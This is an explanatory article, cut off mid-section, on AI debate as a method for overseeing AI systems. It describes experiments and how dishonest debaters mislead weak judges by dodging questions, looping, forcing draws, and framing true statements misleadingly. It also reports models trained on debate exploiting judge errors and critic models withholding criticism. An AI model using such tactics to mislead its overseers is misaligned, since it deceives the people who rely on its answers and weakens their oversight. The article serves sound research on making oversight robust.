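# Evasion, misleading framing and shifting definitions in AI debate

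## What is AI debate, and what does it need in order to work?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions correctly when their human supervisors cannot check the answers on their own. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. The judge rewards the winner, and over many debates both systems learn to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that the truth would be easier to defend than a falsehood, so that a system trained to win would learn to tell the truth.

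An obvious reason to doubt that hope is that people who are right often lose arguments. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's later experiments with human debaters, told Filan in a 2021 podcast interview that debate had once seemed unpromising to her "given how dismal political debate is". By then she thought this was weak evidence, because hardly anyone has tried to design debate rules that favour the truth. Much of the research on AI debate is aimed at finding such rules.

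### Paying for answers that look good

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the outputs that human evaluators prefer. This works as long as the evaluators can tell a good output from a bad one. To show what happens when they can't, *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a layperson who hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look. A lazy, confident, wrong answer may look as good as a careful one and takes less work, so the payment scheme encourages it. An AI system that knows more physics than any evaluator would face the same incentive. Barnes and colleagues also cite a small case that had already occurred at OpenAI, where an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the two-dimensional clip shown to the human evaluator.

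Hiring a second physicist to criticise the first doesn't help a layperson decide whom to believe if each claims to have found a mistake in the other's reasoning. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), an announcement that accompanied the paper, compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses, and juries sometimes get things wrong. Debate needs a way to turn a disagreement between experts into a question that a non-expert can answer.

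### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by asking what a supervisor can do as tasks get harder. A person can demonstrate some tasks for an AI system to copy. There are other tasks a person cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. With still harder tasks, the person cannot tell whether the result is good, but could if someone pointed out the flaw. But the alleged flaw may be bogus, and then someone has to point that out too. Continuing this exchange of objections and replies produces a debate.

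In AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to cover for the other's mistakes. The system trains by self-play, debating a copy of itself, much as Go and chess programs have improved by playing themselves. To save human time, a separate model can learn to predict human judges' verdicts and judge most of the debates.

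The rules of debate don't require either debater to lie. The two may even give the same answer, and Irving and colleagues expected well-trained debaters to both argue for the truth. In experiments, though, researchers usually assign an honest debater to defend the correct answer and a dishonest one to defend a worse answer. This lets them test whether honesty is the best strategy. If the honest debater beats every dishonest one they can produce, then it is, and a system trained to play well should learn to be honest.

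AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They did not say that this holds in every setting. Whether it holds in a given one is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the judge and the rules as much as on the debaters.

In the original design, the debates happen during training, not when a user consults the system. After training, the system can simply state its answer, and the user never sees an argument. Training is supposed to produce a system whose first answer is one it could defend. Barnes stressed to Filan that a single transcript proves rather little, because a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent raised the criticisms that could be made. Many rounds of training give the opponent the skill and the motive to raise them.

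Researchers have also used debate in the other way, letting two existing models argue over a question as it comes up while a judge reads along. This may inform the judge, but it doesn't change the debaters, and a model that has never received a reward for winning has had no occasion to discover which tricks win. A model trained on the judge's verdicts has had many. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), exploiting the judge's errors is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless further rules restrict the players. (The word "debate" has a third use in machine learning, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sets apart: several models discuss a problem and then take a majority vote. There is no judge to persuade in that case.)

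### How a judge can settle a question they could not answer

Irving and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change their mind at every step, and would be wrong to stop before the last one. The exchange ends when one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

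This debate leaves out a lot, including the beaches of Bali and the summer temperatures in Alaska. All the points and counterpoints that bear on the question form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path down it. In theory, a single path is enough because an opponent who wants to win chose it. If any branch of Alice's case were flawed, Bob would have attacked it. So when the path Bob picked ends in a sound claim, the judge has some reason to trust the branches he left alone.

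A counting problem shows the same mechanism precisely. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to some huge number. The judge can't count them, but can add, and can check whether a single number is prime. So Alice has to split her total into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that count the same way, and so on until the range contains only one number, which the judge can check.

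Barnes and colleagues illustrated their rules with a small example. A dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. To reach 9, she says that there are 5 up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The second figure is right (11, 13, 17 and 19), so the honest debater challenges the first. The dishonest debater then says that there are 3 primes up to 5, which is right, and 2 from 6 to 10, which is wrong. When the wrong figure is challenged, she has to claim that there is one prime from 6 to 8 and another that is either 9 or 10. Challenged again, she says that 9 is prime. The judge can reject this without counting any primes, because 9 is 3 times 3.

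The same procedure takes about thirty halvings for a range of a billion numbers. By the end, the false total has become a false statement about one number, and the liar could not have prevented this. Researchers call this narrowing to one disputed sub-claim "recursion".

### The PSPACE result and the debaters it assumes

The holiday and the primes are examples, but Irving and colleagues also proved a general result. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. This is the usual formal criterion for a "feasible" computation.

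If such a judge, H, has to answer a question q alone, it can handle the problems in P, which are those a feasible algorithm can solve. If an AI system proposes an answer x and the judge only has to check it, the judge can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions a feasible algorithm can verify. If a second system then replies with an objection y, the first system wins if some x satisfies the judge whatever y is, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds another "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀) before H. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can handle the problems in PSPACE, which are those an algorithm can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and predicting a physical process over an exponential number of steps, provided that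 its state stays small enough to write down.

A weak judge can get correct answers to problems far too hard for it to solve alone by watching two strong debaters play perfectly. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of the range contains the false count. It also assumes the judge applies a fixed procedure without error. Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only" and did not expect any practical system to solve everything in PSPACE.

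Later theorists have kept the result and worked on the assumption that debaters have no computational limits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) says the 2018 protocol works under that assumption and treats debaters with limits as the unsolved case. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the problem is that an honest debater may be unable to find the flaw in an argument even when both sides know it has one.

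Human judges may also be too biased for debate to work. Irving and colleagues noted that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and asked whether any reply could correct a false belief the judge started with. They took the theorem to suggest that a judge above some threshold of competence is good enough, but nobody knew whether people were above that threshold.

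### What the honest side must be able to do

Barnes and colleagues later stated what debate needs in order to work in practice. The honest debater must be able to focus on the part of the dishonest argument that contains the flaw, and the outcome must depend on whether that part is correct. A dishonest debater then loses if even one claim fails under inspection, which makes it hard to argue for a wrong answer. Without this requirement, both debaters may see the flaw and it may still have no effect on who wins.

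The prime-counting game meets the requirement because its rules give a liar no way to avoid being caught. Alice must split her count when Bob asks, the halves must add up to the whole, and the numeral 9 means the same thing in every round. Ordinary language has no such guarantees, so a debater can decline to answer, create a false impression using only true statements, or use a word in different senses in different rounds.

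The one experiment with AI debaters in the 2018 paper hinted at how much such rules matter. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. When the six pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debate, the honest program won 88.9% of the time when the lying program had to declare a false digit in advance and stick to it. It won only 74.4% of the time when the liar didn't have to commit and could win if the judge guessed any wrong digit. With four pixels, removing the commitment lowered the honest program's win rate from 85.2% to 59.7%, not far above the judge's 48.2% accuracy on random pixels. Most of the advantage of honesty in the four-pixel game therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit. The setting is artificial, since neither program could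 lie about a pixel and both could search through possible moves with full access to the judge.

OpenAI staff also played an informal version with people, in which two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it to a judge who couldn't see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" in this game, because one false claim about the photograph required more, until the honest player could settle the matter by revealing a pixel. Few questions that people care about can be settled by checking one such detail.

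### OpenAI's experiments with human debaters

In 2018 and 2019, language models were too weak to conduct a serious debate in English. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argued that, in the meantime, researchers should run experiments with people in place of the AI debaters, learn how to run good debates, and later apply the lessons to machines. These experiments can be done without machine learning, but they need debaters who know more than the judge, including some who are motivated to lie.

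In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI studied debate using human participants. The debaters, who stood in for highly capable AI systems, understood a set of physics problems well, and the judges did not. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a firm grasp of concepts but very little calculation. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right, with one clearly correct answer but no single decisive argument for it. They dropped a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of why.

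In the first design, which was conventional, the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. It would compare these judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, so the team brought in smart, motivated judges who could talk with the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, because the dishonest debater too often drew attention away from the weak point.

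So the team replaced the statistical comparison with a target. Judges should find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, and both experimenters and participants should feel that the dishonest side is at a fundamental disadvantage. This target was quicker to check than a difference from a baseline, and closer to what the theory requires. A protocol could raise judges' accuracy by a good margin and still leave open a tactic that lets a clever liar win, and training a system on the verdicts would reward it for finding that tactic.

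The team repeatedly ran debates, and when the dishonest side won, they tried to describe exactly how, designed a rule against it, and ran more debates under the new rule. If a set of rules seemed to work, they planned to try to break it with harder questions, more debates, outside adversaries and bounties. They told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, which changed the judge's task from weighing two whole cases to catching one debater in a lie.

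The experiments continued into 2020 with better controls. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that judges hired through Positly, a service that recruits participants for online studies, also gave poor judgements, apparently because they were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. They introduced a screening test, which judges passed only if they answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This was meant to select careful readers who would still find the debate problems hard. In August 2020 the team advertised for honest debaters at $30 an hour and for volunteers who would try to break the protocol. They planned to start with a small pilot, in which Barnes expected to find flaws in the experimental set-up itself.

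These were exploratory exercises. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what she had been doing. The accounts of 2019 and 2020 give a target of 90% but no overall rate at which judges reached it, and few figures for how often either side won. One debate in which a liar escapes by some trick is enough to show that the rules permit it. The missing figures matter more for claims that a new rule stops the trick, because those claims cover every debate in which someone might try it, and the evidence for them is mostly the team's impressions.

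### The ice cube with a bubble in it

In one of the team's debate questions, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

It stays the same. Archimedes' principle says that water pushes up on an object with a force equal to the weight of the water that the object displaces, that is, pushes aside. A floating object neither sinks nor rises, so this force must equal the object's own weight. A floating object therefore displaces exactly its own weight of water. Take a cube containing 90 grams of ice. It displaces 90 grams of water, which is 90 cubic centimetres. When the ice melts it becomes 90 grams of water, which takes up 90 cubic centimetres and exactly fills the space that the ice had occupied below the surface. (This assumes fresh water. In salt water, which is denser, the level would rise a little.)

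The bubble makes no measurable difference. Without it, 90 grams of ice has a volume of about 98 cubic centimetres, of which 8 are above the water. A bubble of 20 cubic centimetres makes the cube larger, but the air weighs only about a fortieth of a gram, so the cube still displaces 90 cubic centimetres of water and floats higher, with 28 above the surface. When the air escapes, the cube loses almost no weight.

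A dishonest debater can still easily make a wrong answer attractive. They might say that the bubble takes up room, and that the water level must fall because this room is lost when the ice melts and the air escapes. Most of this is true, but the argument falsely assumes that the bubble makes the ice displace more water than solid ice of the same weight would. If the honest debater can focus the debate on that assumption, a judge who doesn't know Archimedes' principle could probably decide whether it is true after a few sentences about two cubes of equal weight, one solid and one hollow.

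## How can a debater win by not answering?

In OpenAI's first debates, the honest debater often couldn't get the dishonest one to discuss her false assumption. The two sides exchanged free text, and neither had to respond to what the other had just written. Barnes and colleagues found that a dishonest debater who faced an awkward question could ignore it, pretend to misunderstand it, complain that it was too vague to answer, or reply with a question of her own. Many debates never narrowed to a point of disagreement, and the two sides kept restating the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words.

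Barnes described two more versions to Filan. A debater can respond to a criticism by saying that the real problem is in the opponent's argument, or by answering as if the criticism had been about something else. None of these moves requires a false statement about physics, so the honest debater has nothing to refute.

### The question about uneven ice

Barnes and colleagues published an exchange from a debate about floating icebergs. The honest debater asked his opponent to imagine that the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. He asked whether the water level would still stay the same after the ice melted, however the density varied. She asked what he meant by varying density, and whether the overall density stayed constant. Then she asked why he gave the same answer for two icebergs, A and W, when their densities differed. According to Barnes and colleagues,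 she understood his question and was stalling while trying to take control of the debate.

She had good reason not to answer, because either reply could have hurt her case. The correct answer is yes, because only the iceberg's weight matters, and it weighs the same wherever the dense parts are. But a bubble is an extreme case of uneven density, a region that weighs almost nothing, so if she had said yes, he could have asked why a bubble should be any different. Saying no would have committed her to a false claim about solid ice, which is probably easier to refute than one about bubbles.

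Her request for clarification looks reasonable, and an honest person might have made it, but the clarification wouldn't change the answer. As long as the ice floats in fresh water, the level stays the same whatever the ice's overall density. Her second question helped her more. It suggests that icebergs of different densities should affect the water level differently, which is wrong, but because she only asked a question, she hasn't claimed anything he can challenge. She hasn't answered any questions herself, and he now has to answer two in 350 characters.

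### Why evasion costs nothing in free text

To penalise a dishonest debater for dodging a question, the judge would have to notice that the question was still open, remember it several messages later and hold it against her. The judges in these debates found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. The honest debater can remind them, but this uses up part of his next message, and she can dodge again. Judges also can't rule against everyone who asks for clarification, because honest debaters sometimes need it.

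A debater may lose if she gives a straight answer. If, for example, answering would leave her with a 5% chance of winning and a slightly suspicious dodge would leave her with 30%, she will dodge. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a post on how to score debates, makes the more general point that a dishonest player in a zero-sum debate has a reason to keep attacking honest arguments even if the chance of success is slim.

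Filan asked Barnes whether this was just a reading comprehension problem that a smarter judge wouldn't have. She thought it was more fundamental. Like the layperson listening to two physicists argue, a judge may understand every word and still not know which alleged mistake to investigate. Remembering every open question doesn't help much if the judge can't tell which ones matter.

### The rules of structured debate

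The team's remedy was to make the debaters respond to each other in a fixed format. Each round starts from a claim that one debater defends and an objection that the other defends, such as "there are 9 primes up to 20" and "there are 8". A depth limit determines how many further rounds there can be. In the version that Barnes and colleagues used at the end of 2019, a round goes as follows:

1. Both debaters argue for their positions at the same time. Each gives two to four supporting claims, which must fit into 250 characters together with the claim or objection that they support.
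2. Both debaters then object to the other's argument, again at the same time. They can raise as many objections as they like within 250 characters, either to single claims or to the way the claims fit together.
3. If the depth limit allows another round, each debater concedes or challenges every objection they have received. A conceded objection becomes part of their own argument. By challenging one, they accept that the whole debate may turn on it.
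4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, and the depth limit falls by one.
5. When there are no challenged objections, or no rounds left, the judge decides who has won the current round. That debater wins the whole debate.

Both sides move simultaneously, so neither has the first or last word, and each has to build its own case as well as attack the other's. The team wanted this symmetry partly because a debater who controls the framework of a discussion can mislead the judge with true statements.

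Under these rules, the honest debater in the iceberg exchange could turn his question into an objection that the level stays the same however the density varies. The dishonest debater could no longer reply with a question. If she concedes the objection, it becomes part of her own argument, next to her claim that the bubble matters. If she challenges it, it may become the subject of the next round. Either way, the judge doesn't have to remember that she left a question unanswered.

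### A false total in three rounds

Suppose a shop has eight invoices, for 14, 9, 22, 5, 17, 8, 11 and 6 dollars. They total $92, but a dishonest debater claims they total $102. The judge can do simple sums but has time to look at only one invoice. The depth limit allows two more rounds after the first.

| Round | Subject | Dishonest debater | Honest debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight invoices | 50 + 52 = 102 | 50 + 42 = 92 |
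| 2 | Invoices 5 to 8 | 25 + 27 = 52 | 25 + 17 = 42 |
| 3 | Invoices 7 and 8 | 21 + 6 = 27 | 11 + 6 = 17 |

In the first round, the two sides agree about invoices 1 to 4, so the honest debater objects to the figure of $52 for invoices 5 to 8. His opponent challenges the objection, so the second round is about those four invoices. The third round is about invoices 7 and 8. By then the only disagreement is whether invoice 7 is for $21 or $11, which the judge can check by looking at the invoice.

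Other moves wouldn't have worked. If she had spread the error over both halves, he could have attacked either. If her halves hadn't added up to 102, he could have objected to the structure of her argument. If she had conceded that invoices 5 to 8 come to 42, her own figures would have added up to 92.

A debater can also evade by refusing to break down her answer. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, a question posted on the Alignment Forum, abramdemski (2020) imagined a debater who states the total of a list and sees no reason to split it into halves. If her opponent breaks down his own total, he only gives her more claims to attack. The judge can't add up the whole list, and may trust whichever debater usually tells the truth. Paul Christiano replied that if one debater justifies his answer and the other neither justifies hers nor challenges his, the judge should side with him. So to prevent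 evasion, it isn't enough for the format to ask for supporting claims; judges also have to count missing support against a debater.

abramdemski also worried that a false statement may have no bearing on whether the debater's overall answer is right. If the honest debater had the correct total of 92 but misremembered the halves as 51 and 41, he could lose the whole debate over a slip. This gives debaters a strong incentive to be careful, but it means that a single verdict can be wrong about the original question even when the judge makes no mistake about the last one.

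### Looping, and paying to choose the topic

The 2019 rules didn't specify who chooses which challenged objection to debate next, and to be cautious the team let the dishonest debater choose. Another option is to pick at random between the two debaters' preferences. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that this allows looping, where the dishonest debater returns to the same question every time the choice is hers. The debate may then go on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge can understand.

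How long this takes depends on how much progress the honest debater loses each time his opponent gets to choose. If he has to start over, he needs two choices in a row in the invoice debate, which takes six coin tosses on average. If he needed ten in a row, it would take an average of 2,046. A depth limit would stop the debate much sooner, but probably before the judge had anything to check.

To discourage looping, Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the topic. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do so. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses the next topic. If both are, one is selected at random to choose it.

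Barnes explained to Filan that a judge who had to choose the topic would be guessing, but the debaters know which alleged mistake is real. An honest debater can give up points to choose the topic several times, because he expects to reach a clear error and earn the points back by winning. A dishonest debater who gives up points to search the honest debater's argument for an error will never find one if none exists. If a win is worth 100 points and each choice takes 2, the honest debater can make ten choices, win, and still come out 80 points ahead. After fifty choices, the dishonest debater has given up as many points as a win could bring her.

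Circular arguments become expensive for the same reason. Suppose the dishonest debater supports A with B and B with A. The honest debater can give a different answer and decline to pay. The dishonest debater must then either pay to go round the circle again, which gets her no closer to winning, or let the debate end with a claim that the judge has no reason to accept.

The payments don't remove the coin toss, however. If she is willing to pay after every round, he has to pay about as often as she does, and long arguments may become too expensive for him before they do for her. Raising the price may not help, because in a debate that takes thirty steps, any price above a thirtieth of the value of winning makes the honest debater pay more than he gains by winning. The price has to be high enough to discourage delay and low enough for an honest debater to finish a long argument, and there may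 be no price that does both for every question.

### Playing for a draw

Barnes told Filan that she was just as worried about dishonest debaters who could force a draw as about ones who could win, because a method that keeps producing draws is useless. A debater with a false answer who would lose nearly every debate on the merits can win about half of them if she can make the judge guess. If this works for every false answer, training gives a system no reason to prefer true ones.

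A depth limit ends the debate, but it also lets an evasive debater know how long she has to hold out. In the invoice debate, she could object that the total should have included sales tax. The invoices can't settle what the question meant by "total", so if the remaining rounds are about this, the judge may have to guess. Barnes said that without a payment rule, a debater could at any point send the debate off into some "random, stupid question" that was bound to end in a draw. Under the rule, she has to pay to do this, and the honest debater can pay to switch to a better topic. Barnes and colleagues still listed delay and confusion among their concerns, and thought their own rule for questioning an opponent might create new ways to force a draw.

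A debater can also avoid an argument by saving a point until nobody can answer it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes critic models in a recent training project that withheld their most valuable criticism until the last turn. The post recommends a rule from American policy debate, a competitive school and college format, that bans new arguments in the final speeches. In a comment, Ethan Elasky, who works on AI debate, instead suggested recursion payments, which would let one side pay for another round to explain why the other side's closing point is badly wrong. He also proposed a version of the ban for free-text debates, under which debaters could make an argument only in their first speech or in direct response to something new. These ideas are plausible, but neither the post nor the comment reports testing them.

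### What should a judge infer from a concession?

Debaters may concede an objection for reasons that have little to do with its validity. When a debate ended with no challenged objections, Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that any conceded objection would more likely than not have been shown valid if debated, and that the debaters had raised every obvious good objection. The team was "pretty sure" that this was wrong.

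A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that would win more than 10% of the time, even a bad one. The honest debater should challenge it only if this gives him a better chance of winning than conceding. Suppose he would win a debate about a false objection 85% of the time, but conceding it does so little damage that he would still win 88% of the time. He should then concede. A judge who has been told to treat conceded objections as probably valid will then believe this one, even though the honest debater would have won a debate about it 85% of the time.

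Telling judges to take concessions less seriously doesn't solve this. Conceding then hurts a debater less, so debaters will concede more often, which again changes what a judge should infer from a concession. That inference depends on how debaters decide when to concede, and their decision depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

Claims that nobody challenges raise the same problem. In his answer to abramdemski, Christiano proposed that if N rounds remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended all their statements for N rounds. He acknowledged that this wouldn't be true early in training. Even after training, the judge knows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a longer debate. Christiano said that what to conclude from that is basically the open research question.

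There may be no easy general method for finding the right rule. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) studied a much simpler game in which each debater makes a single move, either presenting an argument or doing nothing. The facts determine which arguments are available to each debater. The judge announces in advance how likely each side is to win for every pair of moves. Working out whether there is a rule of this kind that always picks the right winner is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

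Good rules exist in some cases, though. If the right side has many more arguments available, Heckett and Conitzer show that the judge can announce a random ranking of all possible arguments and favour whoever presents the higher-ranked one. If the right side has ten times as many arguments as the wrong side, and they share none, it will have the top-ranked argument in ten debates out of eleven. This depends on the judge being able to verify arguments, and in a free-text debate a dishonest debater can make up as many as she needs.

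Another approach is to reward debaters for conceding honestly. Elasky noted that concessions make little sense in current training games unless the rules reward them. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a cumulative score that would make admitting defeat better for a debater than continuing a dishonest argument, and would ensure that one dishonest answer creates no incentive for another. A concession would then be better evidence that the debater knew they had lost. The post acknowledges that honesty may not be the only stable strategy, because every argument, good or bad, may have a false rebuttal that convinces the judge at first.

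### What the final round leaves out

Structured debate focuses the judge on one small claim, and the meaning of that claim may depend on what the debaters said earlier. Under the 2019 rules, the judge receives the text of all the rounds but should mostly concentrate on the last and use the others for context. In a version Barnes described to Filan, the judge sees only a question, each debater's answer, and the sub-questions and answers that support it.

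In the prime-number debate, suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 primes between 5 and 10, and the final round is about the second claim. A judge who looks only at this round might count 5 and 7 and decide that the claim is right. But the debater has already counted 5 among the primes up to 5, so only 7 is left. Barnes and colleagues expected a lot of this kind of ambiguity whenever a debate separates a small piece of an argument from the rest. The honest debater can point out that his opponent counted 5 twice, but to follow this objection the judge has to compare two claims, only one of which is now up for debate.

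## How can true statements mislead the judge?

In the invoice debate, the dishonest debater eventually claims that an $11 invoice is for $21, and the judge catches her by looking at the invoice. On many questions, though, she could defend a wrong answer without saying anything false. She could make claims that are each correct but together suggest a false conclusion, a problem that Barnes and Christiano called misleading implications. Or she could break the problem down in the wrong way at the start and then answer each part truthfully. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest arguments often worked like this, and worried that one debater could gain control of the framework everyone used to approach the question.

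The ice cube puzzle allows both tactics. The bubble takes up room and its air escapes, and a judge who hears only these two facts will probably conclude that the water level falls. The dishonest debater could also control the framework by suggesting that the judge consider the ice and the air separately. The 90 grams of ice shrink from 98 to 90 cubic centimetres as they melt, and the 20 cubic centimetres of air escape into the room. Both parts then take up less space in the glass, so the level seems certain to fall.

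Her figures are all correct, so the honest debater could check every one and find no error. But she ignores the part of the cube that was above the waterline. That part had a volume of 28 cubic centimetres, exactly the volume lost in melting, so the meltwater still fills all the space the cube occupied below the surface.

A debater can create a misleading implication at any stage, but controlling the framework matters most early on because the framework determines which claims the debaters examine later.

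### Why people infer more than they hear

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gave an influential account of how speakers convey things they don't say. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said the garage is open, but the driver will assume the passer-by thinks it is or may be. Grice called this kind of unstated message a conversational implicature.

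Listeners can work out an implicature because they assume that speakers are cooperating. Among other things, they expect speakers to say what they believe, give as much information as the conversation requires, and be relevant. If a remark seems to break one of these rules, the listener looks for a further belief of the speaker's that would explain it. Mentioning a shut garage would be irrelevant, so the passer-by must think that it may be open. Listeners can also draw inferences from what is left out. When a teacher's reference for a philosophy job praises only the candidate's English and attendance, the reader infers that the candidate is no good at philosophy, because the teacher must know more and has chosen not to write it.

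The implicature isn't part of what the speaker said, so it can be false even if every word is true. Grice noted that people who break one of the rules "quietly and unostentatiously" may mislead their listeners. If the passer-by knows that the garage is shut, he hasn't lied, but the driver will walk there for nothing.

A judge has more reason to be careful than the driver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Implicature*, one problem with Grice's theory is that many conversations are between adversaries. An interrogator, for example, would be foolish to presume that a prisoner is cooperating. But speakers can mislead by implication even then. In the article's example, a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of a robbery, and he replies that he took his mother to the hospital that day. His reply implies that he wasn't in the bank, but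 he may have gone to both places.

Barnes and colleagues told judges that one debater was honest, but not which one. The judges also had to infer what the debaters left unsaid, because the honest debater had to fit his argument into 250 characters and leave out the obvious steps.

A rule against false implicatures would be hard to enforce. Grice observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, so a debater can always say she didn't mean it. According to the encyclopedia article, his method for working out what a speaker implied can also often produce implicatures that nobody would draw. The judge would have to guess what the debater intended.

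### The Swiss bank account

The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston's film company had sought an arrangement with its creditors. At a 1966 hearing about the company's assets, a creditor's lawyer asked Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He said no. The lawyer asked whether he ever had, and Bronston answered that the company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. Both answers were true, but Bronston had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and more than $180,000 had passed through it. The lawyer then asked whether anyone else held Swiss accounts on his behalf.

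A jury convicted Bronston of perjury and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that in casual conversation, people could reasonably take Bronston's answer to mean that he had never had a personal account. But the law made it a crime to state something one doesn't believe, not to imply it. Burger put the responsibility on the lawyer, who could have cleared up the answer with "a single additional question". He also didn't want juries to guess whether an unresponsive answer was meant to mislead, because even the most earnest witnesses give such answers under pressure.

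This assumes that the questioner notices the evasion. Burger explained in a footnote why a questioner might not, and his explanation is close to Grice's. Competent witnesses don't usually give irrelevant answers, so the lawyer may have assumed that Bronston mentioned the company's account because he had never had one of his own.

An honest debater has an advantage over the lawyer because he knows the facts and can see what his opponent has left out. But his opponent needs to mislead only the judge, so noticing the omission doesn't help the honest debater unless he can get the judge to decide the debate on it.

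Another of Burger's footnotes gives a reason to hold a misleading debater to a stricter standard than Bronston. Fraud law does punish people who deliberately use true statements to create false impressions, because they choose and arrange the statements themselves, while a witness mostly talks about what the lawyers ask. A debater who builds her own argument is more like the fraudster, so by this reasoning she is responsible for the impression it creates. Consistent with this view, Barnes and colleagues told judges that a debater should lose if there was compelling evidence that she had lied or been misleading.

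### Why recursion can miss the false step

Suppose two AI systems debate which of two drugs is safer. In trials, 100 patients took drug A and had 40 adverse events, while 10,000 similar patients took drug B and had 400. B's rate is 4 events per 100 patients, so A's is ten times as high. The dishonest debater has to argue that A is safer. It says that A had 40 adverse events and B had 400, but doesn't mention how many patients took each drug.

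The judge will probably infer that A is safer. Grice's theory would predict this, because someone trying to help has no reason to compare two counts unless the comparison means something.

Recursion catches the liar in the invoice debate because a wrong total requires at least one wrong part. More generally, if a set of claims implies a wrong answer, at least one of the claims must be false. But the two counts don't imply that A is safer, so they can both be true even if A is not safer.

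If the honest debater challenges the figure of 40 or the figure of 400, the next round is about that figure. Because the figure is true, he will lose that round and the whole debate. If he challenges neither, the judge can take both as true, because Barnes and colleagues told judges to trust any claim the debaters agreed on. He can mention the numbers of patients in his own argument, but his opponent doesn't need to dispute them. The next round then has no false claim to examine, and further recursion only takes the judge away from the comparison that matters.

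Newer protocols with stronger guarantees don't automatically solve this. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the opponent of an incorrect claim can efficiently find a flawed sub-claim to show the human judge. That would help in the drug debate only if the step from the counts to the conclusion were one of the sub-claims.

### Making the inference a subject of debate

Barnes and Christiano proposed adding an extra question, or meta-question, to every argument: judging by everything the debaters have asked and answered in the current round, which answer is better? An honest debater who accepts each of the opponent's claims, but not what they suggest, can make this question the subject of the next round and explain there why the claims are misleading. The 2019 rules had already allowed debaters to object to the "overall structure" of an argument, and the meta-question makes that option a standard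 part of every round.

In the drug debate, the honest debater can now accept both counts and dispute the meta-question. He supports his answer with three claims: 100 patients took drug A, 10,000 took drug B, and at A's rate, 10,000 patients would have had 4,000 adverse events instead of 400. If the dishonest debater denies any of these, the judge can look up the patient numbers in the trial reports and do the multiplication. She could also say that the number of patients doesn't matter, but then she has to argue that giving a drug to a hundred times as many people shouldn't lead to more adverse events.

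This works only if the honest debater can bring in the numbers of patients. The meta-question is about the answers given "in this round", and if these include only the two counts, A does look safer. So the honest debater has to mention the patients either in his first argument or when he disputes the meta-question. Barnes and Christiano presumably meant to allow this, since a debater often can't explain why an implication is misleading without adding a fact.

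With the meta-question, the judge also doesn't need to decide what the dishonest debater meant. The debater can say that she only reported the counts and never claimed they settled the matter, but if they don't settle it, she hasn't supported her answer.

### When the dishonest debater disputes relevance

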